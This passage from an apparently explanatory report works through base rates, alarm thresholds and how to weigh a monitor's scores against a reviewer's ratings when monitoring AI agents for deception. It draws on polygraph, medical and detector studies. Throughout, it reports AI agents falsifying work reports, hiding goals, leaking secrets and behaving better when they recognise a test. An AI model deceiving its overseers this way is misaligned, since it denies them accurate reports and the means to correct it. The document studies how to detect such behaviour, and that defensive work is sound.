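At the lenient threshold, the agency would have to investigate about 200 loyal employees for every spy it caught. The strict threshold classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. It makes 47 errors, while passing everyone would make only 10, which illustrates Meehl and Rosen's point.

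The committee called this "an unacceptable choice" and concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. It did not reject them for investigating specific incidents, where the base rate is much higher. The National Research Council compared the two uses for a test with an accuracy index of 0.80 and a threshold that catches half of the liars. Among criminal suspects who each have a 50% chance of being guilty, 81% of those who fail the test are guilty. In a screened population where 1 in 1,000 is guilty, about 0.4% of those who fail are guilty. A detector whose alarms are reliable when overseers investigate suspicious incidents may therefore be unreliable when they use it to monitor all traffic.

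If agencies screened with polygraphs at all, the committee wanted them to treat a failed test only as a reason for detailed investigation, never as grounds for action against the employee. Doctors can screen with imperfect tests because they usually have a more accurate test for people who test positive, but there was no such follow-up test for people who failed a polygraph.

Overseers of AI models are often better off than the polygraph examiner because they can check a claim against other evidence. If an agent reports that it sent a file, a reviewer can check the server log, which is far more accurate than any probe. But for some claims, such as a model's denial that it has a hidden goal, there may be nothing to check. A company that gets an alarm on such a claim is in much the same position as the examiner.

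The National Research Council committee also warned that officials who trust the polygraph too much may relax other precautions because employees have passed it. The committee accepted that screening might still deter spies or prompt confessions, but that depends on what employees believe about the machine. It had no evidence that a real polygraph draws out more confessions than an inert box that employees believe is a polygraph.

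Congress had directed the Energy Department to revise its programme with the review in mind. The matter was still unsettled six years later, when the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) listed both expanding polygraph screening and ending it among the options.

### How people handle base rates

*Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, an article in *Psychological Science*, credits Meehl and Rosen with noticing that their colleagues tended to mistake the share of people with a condition who show a sign for the share of people showing the sign who have the condition. A reviewer would make the same mistake by taking the 37% hit rate as the chance that a flagged transcript is deceptive.

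This is an example of base-rate neglect, a term that *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) uses when people ignore the base rate or give it far too little weight. The paper describes an experiment in which Casscells and colleagues questioned 60 people at Harvard Medical School (20 house officers, 20 fourth-year students and 20 attending physicians) about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with a false-positive rate of 5%. They asked for the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease. If the test catches every case, 1,000 people produce 1 true positive and about 50 false ones, so the answer is about 2%. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer. Almost half said 95%, and the average was 56%.

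Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, had earlier found the same tendency with written descriptions, which are closer to what a reviewer reads. They told 85 people that psychologists had written short sketches of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that the numbers were reversed. Both groups read the same five sketches and estimated the chance that each person described was an engineer, with a bonus for accuracy. By Bayes' rule, a sketch that the first group rated at 50% should have received about 84% from the second. The first group's estimates averaged 50%, and the second group's averaged 55%.

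The participants knew how to use the proportions. When they had no sketch of a man, they correctly answered 30% and 70%. But when they read a sketch that the researchers had written to be useless for telling engineers from lawyers, they disregarded these base rates, and the median answer in both groups was 50%.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that warnings about accuracy may not help much. Participants read sketches of schoolboys and ranked the subjects the boys might have gone on to study. Kahneman and Tversky told some participants that such predictions are right about 55% of the time, and told others about 27%. The low-accuracy group was less confident (56% against 70%), but its rankings were no closer to the base rates. If reviewers react similarly, telling them that a detector is unreliable will lower their confidence but won't change their conclusions.

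People reason better about base rates when they see counts instead of probabilities. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, gave 60 students in Salzburg 15 problems, sometimes with probabilities and sometimes with counts. In one problem, 10 of every 1,000 women have breast cancer, 8 of those 10 get a positive mammogram, and so do 95 of the 990 without cancer. This means 8 of the 103 women with positive mammograms have cancer. Students reasoned correctly in 46% to 50% of their answers with counts, and in 16% to 28% with probabilities. Counts are easier because they already include the base rate, so one only has to add 8 and 95 to get the total number of positives. Percentages of each group don't include the base rate, and in a second study students did no better with them than with probabilities.

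Counts help people work out these probabilities, but most still get the answer wrong. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) found that counts helped physicians too, 46% of whom then reached the right answer. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, pooled 90 effects from 30 papers and also found that counts help. But the success rate in that meta-analysis was only 24% with counts, up from 4% with probabilities, as Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) note in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*. In a study of 342 college students, Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, found that counts mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. Instead of leaving the arithmetic to reviewers, a company would do better to calculate the share of true alarms itself and show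 them the result as a count, such as "about 37 of every 1,036 alarms are true".

Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, argues that researchers have oversold the fallacy. On Koehler's reading of the experiments, people almost always use base rates to some degree. They do so more when they have learned the rates through experience, when they can think in counts, and when the base rate is more informative than the details of the case. The engineer study fits this milder view, because the difference between 50% and 55% was small but statistically significant.

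Some of Tversky and Kahneman's evidence also suggests that people are readier to use a base rate when it comes with a reason. In one of their problems, 85% of a city's cabs are green and the rest blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time identifies the cab in a hit-and-run accident as blue. The correct probability that it was blue is 41%, but the typical answer is 80%. When the problem instead said that green cabs account for 85% of accidents, which suggests that their drivers are careless, the median answer dropped to 60%. They also note that base rates have more influence when people make many judgments and learn the outcomes.

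Reviewers who investigate alarms every day and learn the outcomes will therefore probably not neglect the base rate as badly as the Harvard participants did, though they may come to expect false alarms and miss the rare true one. A manager who sees a single alarm about an important model is more likely to neglect the base rate.

### When nobody knows the base rate

Koehler also complains that laboratory problems include an exact base rate, whereas base rates in real problems are ambiguous, unreliable and unstable. Overseers face the real kind of problem, because no company knows how often its models deceive.

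The National Research Council faced the same difficulty with spies and concluded that one can at least set rough limits on the base rate. The FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. Even if the security agencies had ten times as many serious threats as the press reported, the base rate would be far below 1%. The committee added that the rate depends on the offence, since many more employees disclose secrets to a partner than commit espionage. An overseer of AI models should likewise expect exaggerated progress reports and concealed plans to occur at different rates.

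A company can estimate an upper limit on the base rate of deception by checking transcripts at random. If reviewers examine n transcripts and find no deception, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n, so 3,000 clean transcripts are enough to rule out rates much above 1 in 1,000. But this assumes the reviewers would recognise every deception. If they would recognise only half, the limit doubles to 1 in 500, and the check can't limit the rate of any kind of deception they can never recognise.

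The company can learn much less from the number of alarms. It would expect about 1,004 alarms a month at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, and 1,036 at 1 in 1,000. Chance alone shifts the monthly total by about 30, so a tenfold rise in deception could easily go unnoticed. Investigating the alarms is more useful. Where an investigation can settle whether an alarm was true, the company can count how many of last month's alarms were true without first estimating a base rate.

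An overseer also has to choose a reference class, the group of cases from which to take the base rate. Suppose that a tool failed partway through the task in 2,000 of the company's 100,000 transcripts, and that these 2,000 include 50 of the 100 deceptions. If the detector works equally well everywhere, 49% of the alarms in this group are true, compared with 1.9% elsewhere, so the company-wide figure of 3.6% is a poor estimate for either group.

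A narrow class fits the case better but has fewer checked examples for estimating its base rate. Levi (1996), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, a reply to Koehler, draws attention to this interaction between precision and reference class, and to the possibility that a probability judgment may have no single definite value. A sensible compromise is to use the narrowest class in which the company has checked enough transcripts to estimate both the base rate and the false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate has to be estimated within the class because failed tools might also set off the detector. A reviewer who has already used the tool failure to choose the class must not count it again as a suspicious sign in the transcript.

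Even then, calculating with a range is safer than calculating with one number. An appendix to the polygraph review, *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, does this for four base rates and several levels of accuracy. With a threshold that catches half of the guilty, lowering the accuracy index from 0.90 to 0.70 multiplies false alarms per true alarm by about six, while lowering the base rate from 1 in 2 to 1 in 1,000 multiplies them by about a thousand.

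The same is true of the invented detector. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, raising its hit rate from a fifth to three quarters increases the share of alarms that are true from 2% to 7%. Raising the base rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 increases that share from 0.4% to 27%. Across this whole range, an alarm alone never makes deception more likely than not, so the company can decide against treating alarms as verdicts without a better estimate of the base rate. It does need a better estimate to decide how many reviewers to hire for follow-up, if 4 true alarms a month would justify a different team from 370.

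Software could make this kind of check routine. In *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2025) regard blind acceptance of an AI system's advice as a form of base-rate neglect. They propose an interface that asks users for their own probability first, then shows the system's suggestion and its reliability, and then calculates the combined probability. A slider lets users see how much the answer depends on their starting estimate. The interface is still a prototype, and there is no evidence yet that it improves decisions.

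Base rates from safety tests can be too high for ordinary use, because researchers often build the tests to give the model a reason or an opportunity to deceive. About 11% of the agent runs that Zhang and colleagues recorded contained a falsification. At that base rate, 82% of the invented detector's alarms would be true, compared with 3.6% in the company's own traffic. In other test sets, the researchers chose the proportion of deceptive cases.

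To translate a test result into a base rate for ordinary use, one has to know how often ordinary use presents the same temptation:

base rate = t × r₁ + (1 − t) × r₀

Here t is the share of ordinary cases that are as tempting as the test, r₁ is the rate of deception in those cases, and r₀ is the rate in all the others. If a model deceives in 10% of tempting cases, 1 ordinary case in 100 is that tempting, and the model is otherwise honest, the base rate is 1 in 1,000. A company can estimate t by searching its own traffic for situations like those in the test. It has less evidence for r₀, because a test built around one temptation provides no information about deception that has other causes. The test may also underestimate r₁ if the model recognises the test and behaves better than it would in ordinary use.

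## Where to set the alarm threshold

So far, the invented company has used an arbitrary threshold that flags 1% of honest transcripts. Lowering that rate to 0.1% would produce about 110 flags a month and catch 14 of the 100 deceptions, while raising it to 5% would produce more than 5,000 flags and catch 64. The best threshold depends on how rare deception is and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

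### The signal detection model

Signal detection theory treats the evidence in each case as a point on a single scale. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with a simplified glaucoma example. Healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 and above will miss some diseased eyes and diagnose glaucoma in some healthy ones.

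A more accurate test has less overlap between the scores of cases it should flag and cases it shouldn't, but some overlap nearly always remains. According to CREATE's *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022), the scores of dangerous and harmless airline passengers overlap however good the screening algorithm is, so somebody has to choose a threshold for extra screening.

The ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic") shows all the available choices. It plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, from the strictest at the bottom left to the most lenient at the top right. AUROC is the area under this curve. Three points on the company's curve are:

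| False-alarm rate | Deceptions caught, of 100 | False alarms a month | Likelihood ratio of a score exactly at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14 | 100 | 65 |
| 1% | 37 | 999 | 14 |
| 5% | 64 | 4,995 | 3.6 |

The last column is also the slope of the curve at that point. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the slope is 14, although an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 37. The 37 is an average over all flagged transcripts, including those with very high scores, while the 14 applies to a transcript that only just reaches the threshold. The slope is the relevant number for choosing a threshold, because a small change in the threshold affects only borderline transcripts.

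The curve separates how well someone can tell the cases apart from how willing they are to say "deceptive", which a hit rate mixes together. Swets and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who might catch 80% of cancers and wrongly flag 20% of healthy women when acting on a 5% chance of cancer. If the same radiologist were more cautious and acted on a 2% chance, they might catch 95% of cancers and wrongly flag 50% of healthy women, with no change in skill.

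People can differ widely in this willingness without anyone noticing. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians looked for cracks using ultrasound and 133 using eddy currents. According to Swets and colleagues, the technicians' false-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%. Skill varied too, mostly between bases, but the technicians clearly had no common standard for how suspicious a reading had to be before they reported a crack. Similarly, two reviewers who disagree about a transcript may see the same evidence in it and differ only in how much evidence they require before flagging it.

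### Deriving the best threshold

Consider all the transcripts that have one particular score, x, and let p be the base rate. Flagging them produces a false alarm for every honest one, at a total cost proportional to

(1 − p) × P(x | honest) × cost of a false alarm

Passing them produces a miss for every deceptive one, at a total cost proportional to

p × P(x | deceptive) × cost of a miss

The company should flag them if passing them would cost more, which is when

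P(x | deceptive) / P(x | honest) > (1 − p) / p × cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

The left side is the likelihood ratio of the score. A transcript is worth flagging when this ratio exceeds the odds that a transcript is honest, multiplied by the harm of a false alarm relative to that of a miss. If higher scores always have higher likelihood ratios, there is a single threshold above which every score is worth flagging.

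Swets and colleagues credit the formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954. Their version also includes the benefits of correct decisions, so "the cost of a miss" means how much worse it is to miss a deception than to flag it. If reviewers recognise only half of the deceptions they read, flagging a deceptive transcript does half as much good, so the company should halve the cost of a miss in the formula.

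Suppose a miss is 200 times as bad for the company as a false alarm. The odds of honesty are 999 to 1, so the likelihood ratio must exceed 999 / 200, or about 5, to justify a flag. With the example's bell curves, a score z standard deviations above the honest average has a likelihood ratio of e^(2z − 2), which reaches 5 when z is 1.8. About 3.6% of honest transcripts and 58% of deceptive ones score above that. The company would get about 3,600 flags a month, more than three times as many as at the 1% rate.

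In this example, a weaker detector should have a higher threshold. If d′ were 1 instead of 2 (an AUROC of 0.76, close to what the better probes scored on trained lies), the best false-alarm rate would fall to 1.7%, and the detector would catch only 13 of the 100 deceptions. Lowering the threshold to catch more would mostly add false alarms.

The formula also shows why a threshold that suits one group of cases may be wrong for another. Swets and colleagues describe how manufacturers chose thresholds for HIV tests for screening donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood. The thresholds stayed the same when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people, and across groups with anywhere from 30 to 45,000 infections per 100,000 people. If the consequences of correct and incorrect results were the same in every group, the likelihood ratio at the best threshold would have ranged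 from about 3,000 in the group with the fewest infections to about 1 in the group with the most.

The company could gain a lot by adjusting its threshold in this way. Half of its deceptions are in the 2,000 transcripts that involve a failed tool. If the detector works equally well everywhere, the best false-alarm rate is 43% for those transcripts and 1.6% for the rest. Together the two thresholds catch about 70 deceptions with 2,500 flags, while the single threshold catches 58 with 3,600.

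These calculations depend on the bell curves, and measured hit rates at strict thresholds can be far from what the curves predict. With a real detector, the company should count hits and false alarms on labelled transcripts at each candidate threshold, adjust the counts to its own base rate, and choose the threshold with the lowest total cost.

### When there are too few reviewers

If the company can review only 1,000 transcripts a month, it can't use the best threshold. Its reviewers should instead read the 1,000 highest-scoring transcripts, which catches 37 deceptions at a false-alarm rate of about 0.96%.

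The company should then work out how much worse than a false alarm a miss would have to be for this threshold to be the best one. The likelihood ratio at the threshold is 14.6, and 999 / 14.6 is about 68, so the company is acting as if a miss were 68 times as bad as a false alarm. The next transcripts in the queue contain about 68 honest ones for every deceptive one, so a company that believes a miss is 200 times as bad should review those too. Expanding from 1,000 to 3,600 reviews would find 21 more deceptions, an average of about one per 125 additional reviews.

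Stating the ratio also exposes changes that nobody chose. If traffic and deceptions both double while the number of reviews stays at 1,000, the threshold rises, the hit rate falls from 37% to 28%, and the implied ratio drops to about 41. The company would then be treating misses as less serious only because its traffic had grown.

### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin's 2006 paper, *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a convenient way to compare thresholds and detectors. The method starts from the threshold probability, the lowest chance of disease at which a patient would accept treatment, because it shows how the patient weighs unnecessary treatment against untreated disease.

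Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain this with a doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. That is a threshold probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor regards a missed cancer as 9 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Net benefit uses these odds, w, to convert false alarms into the same unit as hits:

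net benefit = hit rate × base rate − false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate) × w

For the company, w is 1/200. At the best threshold, 58 hits minus 1/200 of the 3,558 false alarms leaves a net benefit of 40 per 100,000 transcripts, which is as good as finding 40 deceptions with no false alarms. Flagging nothing has a net benefit of zero, and flagging everything has a net benefit of about −400. Vickers and colleagues recommend a test only if it beats both of these policies across the whole range of threshold probabilities that a reasonable person might hold.

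A detector with a lower AUROC can have a higher net benefit. In one exploratory analysis, Gao optimised a monitor only for false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold set for a 10% limit it caught more cases (81% against 78%) and raised fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for a 5% limit failed, so the method is not reliable, but the 10% result shows why a company should compare detectors at the threshold it would use.

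### Testing the common defaults

Many organisations choose a threshold by habit. Here is how three common habits would work for the company if a miss costs 200 times as much as a false alarm:

| Rule | False-alarm rate | Deceptions caught | False alarms | Cost ratio for which it is best | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum accuracy | 0.0004% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed 1% | 1% | 37 | 999 | 70 | 32 |
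| The optimal rule | 3.6% | 58 | 3,558 | 200 | 40 |
| Youden's index | 15.9% | 84 | 15,850 | 999 | 5 |

If the company sets the threshold to maximize accuracy, which counts every error the same, it will flag about one transcript a month and miss 99 deceptions. In *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, Metz (1979) used the limitations of accuracy to argue for ROC curves.

Researchers often choose the threshold that maximizes Youden's index, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that the index weighs false positives and false negatives equally only when half of the cases are positive. *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* describes the index as giving the two errors equal weight, but that would not be true for the company, which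 has 999 honest transcripts for every deceptive one. The index gives equal weight to the two error rates, and one percentage point of false alarms is 999 times as many errors as one percentage point of misses. Maximizing the index is therefore right for the company only if a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm. Smits accepts that the index can make sense for medical screening, where a positive result only sends a person to a doctor.

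The fixed 1% rate does best of the three here, but partly by luck. It would be the best choice for a cost ratio of 7 if the base rate were 1 in 100, and for a cost ratio of about 700 if the base rate were 1 in 10,000. It is still useful for comparing detectors across studies, and it makes the workload predictable.

### Long runs with many alarms

False alarms add up when a detector scores an agent at every step. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), a study of detectors for industrial plants, starts from the number of decisions a detector makes. One that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means about 29 false alarms a day, and 0.1% means about 3.

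How fast false alarms accumulate depends on whether they fall in the same runs. If false alarms at different steps are independent, a run of 20 steps with a 5% false-alarm rate at each step has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Gao points out that without independence, the rate for a whole run could be as low as the rate for one step or as high as the sum of the rates for all the steps.

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured this on AI agents. One agent repeatedly asked another for a secret, such as a password-like token, that the second agent's operator had told it never to share. A probe read the second agent's activations before each output, with a threshold that flagged 5% of outputs in harmless control runs. The probe caught 31 of 38 leaks. But it also flagged at least one output in 59% of the runs where the agent never gave in, which typically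 had 23 scored outputs. If flags were independent, that figure would have been 69%, so the clustering of flags within runs reduced false alarms only slightly. A company that halted agents at the first flag would have stopped most of the agents that kept the secret.

The remedy is to define the false-alarm rate over the whole run. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) count a safe run as a false alarm if any of its steps triggers an alarm. They choose a single threshold that keeps this rate below a set limit. In practice, a company would record the most suspicious score from each of many honest runs and set the threshold so that only, say, 1% of those scores exceed it. Schirmer and colleagues tested the method on maths solutions and harmful conversations, using scores from separate models rather than probes. It kept false alarms within the limit, was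 competitive with more complicated statistical tests, and raised alarms earlier than they did.

To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, a company needs at least 59 honest runs, according to Gao. If 5% of honest runs scored above some level, the chance that none of 59 would do so is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The same calculation for a 1% limit gives 299 runs. One of Gao's tests had only 23 honest cases for setting the threshold, too few to support even a 10% limit.

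The runs used to set the threshold must also resemble those the detector will monitor. In another of Gao's tests, thresholds meant to allow at most 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20% on new cases. Raghav found that a threshold set on the probe's own training runs with a target of 5% false alarms flagged 29% of new runs in which the agent never gave in.

Another way to suppress stray alarms is to require several suspicious tokens in a row. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested runs of 16 and 64 tokens, lowering the threshold each time to keep false alarms at 5%. The lower threshold flagged more tokens before a failure, but the alarm came no earlier because it could sound only after a full run.

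### Clearing, reviewing and acting

A company can also use two thresholds, clearing transcripts with low scores, reviewing those in the middle, and acting immediately on the highest. Swets and colleagues describe American law schools that do this with an index of grades and test scores. The admissions committee admits applicants above the upper threshold unless the rest of the application reveals a flaw, rejects those below the lower one unless something unusual counts in their favor, and concentrates on those in between.

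The same comparison of costs gives both thresholds. The lower one, between clearing and reviewing, has already been derived. The upper one depends on what the immediate action adds. Suppose the company can pause an agent until a reviewer is free. Pausing a deceptive agent prevents further harm equal to the cost of 50 reviews, and pausing an honest one loses the company the cost of 5 reviews. Pausing is then worthwhile when the odds of deception are above 1 to 10, which requires a likelihood ratio of about 100. At that threshold, the company would pause 58 agents a month, about 10 of them deceptive.

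Shutting an agent down without review is much harder to justify. If a wrongful shutdown costs as much as 20 reviews, the company should skip the review only when it is at least 95% sure of deception. That requires a likelihood ratio of about 19,000, which only about 1 in 23,000 deceptive transcripts would reach.

Raghav recommends a similar arrangement for agents, in which a lenient threshold for each output sends it to review and a strict threshold for each run halts the agent. The strict threshold misses many leaks. When set to flag about 1 in 20 of the runs in which the agent kept the secret, the probe caught only 10 of the 38 leaking runs in time, and this result is optimistic because Raghav chose the threshold on the test runs. Requiring a text classifier or monitor to agree before halting didn't help, as the best such pairing caught 9. Raghav concludes that the review should go to someone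 or something with different information, because a second check on the same input adds little.

### If nobody knows the costs

One objection is that nobody can say how many false alarms a missed deception is worth. Swets and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, noting that no court has ever given a number for how many harmless people a hospital may detain to avoid releasing one violent patient. Professionals also disagree widely about thresholds. In a survey of directors of AIDS testing centres, 43% would advise a patient against pregnancy if the probability of infection was above 15%, while 30% would do so only if it was at least 95%.

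The usual reply to people who refuse to name a cost ratio is that, as Swets and colleagues put it, "any threshold implies some cost-benefit structure." Making that structure explicit lets others criticise and improve it. Smits argues mathematically that every threshold in use is the best one for some cost ratio. Vickers and colleagues add that without a threshold probability, nobody would know whether a predicted risk of 40% was high enough to act on.

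A threshold implies a ratio between how bad a miss is and how bad a false alarm is, but the person who chose the threshold may not believe in that ratio. A manager who picks 1% because it is customary doesn't necessarily think a miss is 70 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio is most useful as a question for that manager: would you have someone read 70 more honest transcripts to find one more deception? People can often answer that even if they can't put a number on the harm of a deception. Their answer is a judgment about what matters. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* calls the choice between errors in medicine "a clinical decision, not a statistical one". Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues more generally that the way people agree to score decisions determines which rule is best, so a dispute about the threshold is often a dispute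 about the scoring.

The company needs to know the ratio only to within a factor of two or three. If the true ratio is 200 and the company uses 100 or 400, its total costs rise by only 6% to 9%. Knowing just which error is more important to avoid, which Smits suggests is enough, is too little when deception is rare. The 1% rate, the optimal rule and Youden's index are all consistent with a miss being worse, but they range from 1,000 to 16,000 flags a month.

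A single ratio also can't cover every kind of deception. Catching an exaggerated progress report might be worth 20 reviews, and catching concealed sabotage might be worth 10,000. At a ratio of 10,000, the best threshold would flag 56% of all transcripts. The detector would then save reviewers less than half of their reading, so the company would probably do better to limit what its agents can do than to keep adjusting the threshold.

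## How much weight each judgment should get

The threshold calculations used only the detector's score as evidence. Once a reviewer reads a transcript, the company also has the reviewer's judgment, which may conflict with the score. The weight each should get depends on how accurate each is and how often both are wrong about the same transcripts.

### Adding independent judgments

Suppose the reviewer gives each transcript a suspicion rating from 0 to 100. To compare these ratings with the detector's scores, the company takes each rating or score, subtracts the average for honest transcripts, and divides by the standard deviation. The average honest transcript is then at 0 on both scales. The average deceptive transcript is at d₁ on the detector's scale and d₂ on the reviewer's, where d₁ is the detector's d′ and d₂ is the reviewer's.

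The simplest case is when the two judgments are independent given the truth. Among honest transcripts, a high score then doesn't make a high rating any more likely, and the same holds among deceptive ones. Bayes' rule then lets the company multiply the two likelihood ratios or, equivalently, add their logarithms. With equal bell curves, the log likelihood ratio of a score x₁ is d₁x₁ − d₁²/2, so for a score x₁ and a rating x₂ the total is

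d₁x₁ + d₂x₂ − (d₁² + d₂²)/2

The last term is the same for every transcript, so only the weighted sum affects the ranking. The best weight for each judgment is therefore its d′.

The accuracy of any weighted sum follows from the same setup. With weights w₁ and w₂, the averages for deceptive and honest transcripts are w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ apart, and the standard deviation is √(w₁² + w₂²), so

combined d′ = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂) / √(w₁² + w₂²)

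With the best weights this comes to √(d₁² + d₂²), which Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, use as the upper limit for a person and an aid working together. With equal weights it is (d₁ + d₂)/√2. For the invented company's detector, which has a d′ of 2, two imaginary reviewers would make this difference:

| Reviewer's d′ | Combined d′, best weights | Deceptions caught at 1% false alarms | Combined d′, equal weights | Deceptions caught at 1% false alarms |
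|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 2 | 37 | – | – |
| 0.5 | 2.06 | 40 | 1.77 | 29 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 57 | 2.47 | 56 |

The weaker reviewer would rate a random deceptive transcript as more suspicious than a random honest one about 64% of the time, which is better than guessing. But even with the best weights, adding this reviewer's ratings to the detector's would catch only three more deceptions a month, and the reviewer would have to rate all 100,000 transcripts. If the company gave this reviewer and the detector equal weight, it would catch eight fewer deceptions than with the detector alone. With the stronger reviewer, equal weights would work almost as well as the best ones.

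Equal weights beat the detector alone only if (d₁ + d₂)/√2 is greater than d₁, which means the reviewer's d′ (d₂) must be more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the detector's (d₁). For this detector, the reviewer needs a d′ of at least 0.83.

Pezzulo, Roche and Saint-Bauzel (2021), in *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, found this limit in pairs of people. Each person judged which of two images contained an odd item. When they disagreed, they chose together by moving linked handles that let each feel how hard the other was pushing. The pair did better than its better member if the less sensitive partner had more than 0.4 times the other's sensitivity, and worse if the ratio was lower. This is probably because the partners were sharing confidence, and someone who is bad at a task can be as confident as someone who is good at it.

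The weights don't have to be exact. The ideal ratio for the weaker reviewer is 4 to 1 in the detector's favour, but any ratio above about 1.9 to 1 improves on the detector alone.

### When both make the same mistakes

Because the detector and the reviewer often work from the same text, a harmless story about a swindler might raise both the score and the rating. Let r be the correlation between scores and ratings among honest transcripts, and assume it is the same among deceptive ones. With the best weights,

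combined d′² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁·d₂) / (1 − r²)

If r is 0.25, the weaker reviewer adds nothing, because (4 + 0.25 − 0.5) / 0.9375 = 4, so the combined d′ is still 2. For the stronger reviewer, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the combined d′ from 2.5 to 2.08.

The best weights are now proportional to d₁ − r·d₂ for the detector and d₂ − r·d₁ for the reviewer. The reviewer's weight is zero when r equals d₂/d₁ and negative at higher correlations, so a suspicious rating would then count slightly in the model's favour. This is because the rating would mainly reflect that the transcript is of a kind that inflates both judgments, and subtracting it would correct the score. That correction requires a very good estimate of r, so a company would usually do better to leave the rating out.

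Two judgments are more informative together when their errors tend to be opposite than when their errors are independent, as *Normative evidence weighing and accumulation in correlated environments* explains for observations in general. At an error correlation of −0.25, even the weaker reviewer would raise the combined d′ to 2.25. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* gives two conditions for a useful team, that its members make different errors and that each member is more accurate when more confident. People and language models met both conditions when they predicted the results of neuroscience studies. This is a reason for the company to have reviewers check server logs, which the detector doesn't receive, even if the reviewers become no better at reading transcripts.

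The company can measure r without finding any deceptions by correlating scores with ratings on transcripts it has verified as honest. About 400 such transcripts would be enough to estimate r to within roughly 0.1.

### Counting the score twice

All of this assumes that the reviewer has not seen the score. A reviewer who has seen it will probably let it influence the rating, and if the company then adds the score to the rating, it counts the score twice.

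Suppose the prior odds that a transcript is deceptive are 1 to 999. The transcript triggers an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 37, and the reviewer's own reading multiplies the odds by a further 3.3. The odds are now about 1 to 8, a probability of 11%. A reviewer who knows about the alarm and reasons perfectly will report 11%. If the company treats that report as independent of the alarm and multiplies the odds by 37 again, it gets 82%.

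Double counting also makes reviewers look more skilful than they are. If the weaker reviewer adds the score to their own impression, their ratings will have a d′ of 1.77 instead of 0.5. If the company then treated these ratings as independent of the score, it would calculate a combined d′ of 2.67, although the highest d′ possible from combining the two judgments is 2.06.

Double counting affects the ranking of transcripts much less. If the company weighted the score and these contaminated ratings by their apparent d′ values, the true combined d′ would be 2.05, almost the maximum. Double counting is therefore a minor problem if the company only uses the ranking to decide which transcripts to read next, but a serious one if it acts on the stated probability.

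The score's influence will vary with the reviewer and the case, so the company can't reliably subtract it from the ratings. It is safer to collect each rating before anyone sees the score. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a similar procedure, in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately. Hiding the score isn't enough if reviewers receive only flagged transcripts, because they can infer that there was an alarm.

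### Requiring agreement or accepting either verdict

Often the company will have only two yes-or-no verdicts. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, show that if the voters are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best rule is a weighted vote. A voter who is right with probability p gets a weight proportional to log(p / (1 − p)). With only two voters, the more accurate one wins every disagreement, so the vote is no better than that voter alone. To do better, the company needs a third voter or verdicts that give a degree of suspicion.

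When deception is rare, the company has reason to treat the two kinds of disagreement differently. It can act only if both the detector and the reviewer find deception, or it can act if either does.

If the reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 is equally ready to give either verdict, they have a hit rate of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 23%. If their judgment is independent of the detector and both must agree, 29 of the 37 true alarms and about 230 of the 999 false ones remain. The share of flags that are true rises from 3.6% to about 11%. The company could also cut false alarms to about 230 by raising the detector's threshold, but it would then catch only 20 deceptions rather than 29, so the reviewer improves on the detector alone.

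Giving the reviewer a veto can still be a mistake. The alarms they reject include about 90 honest transcripts for every deceptive one. The veto makes sense if missing a deception is 50 times as bad as investigating an honest transcript, but if it is 200 times as bad, the company should investigate the rejected alarms too.

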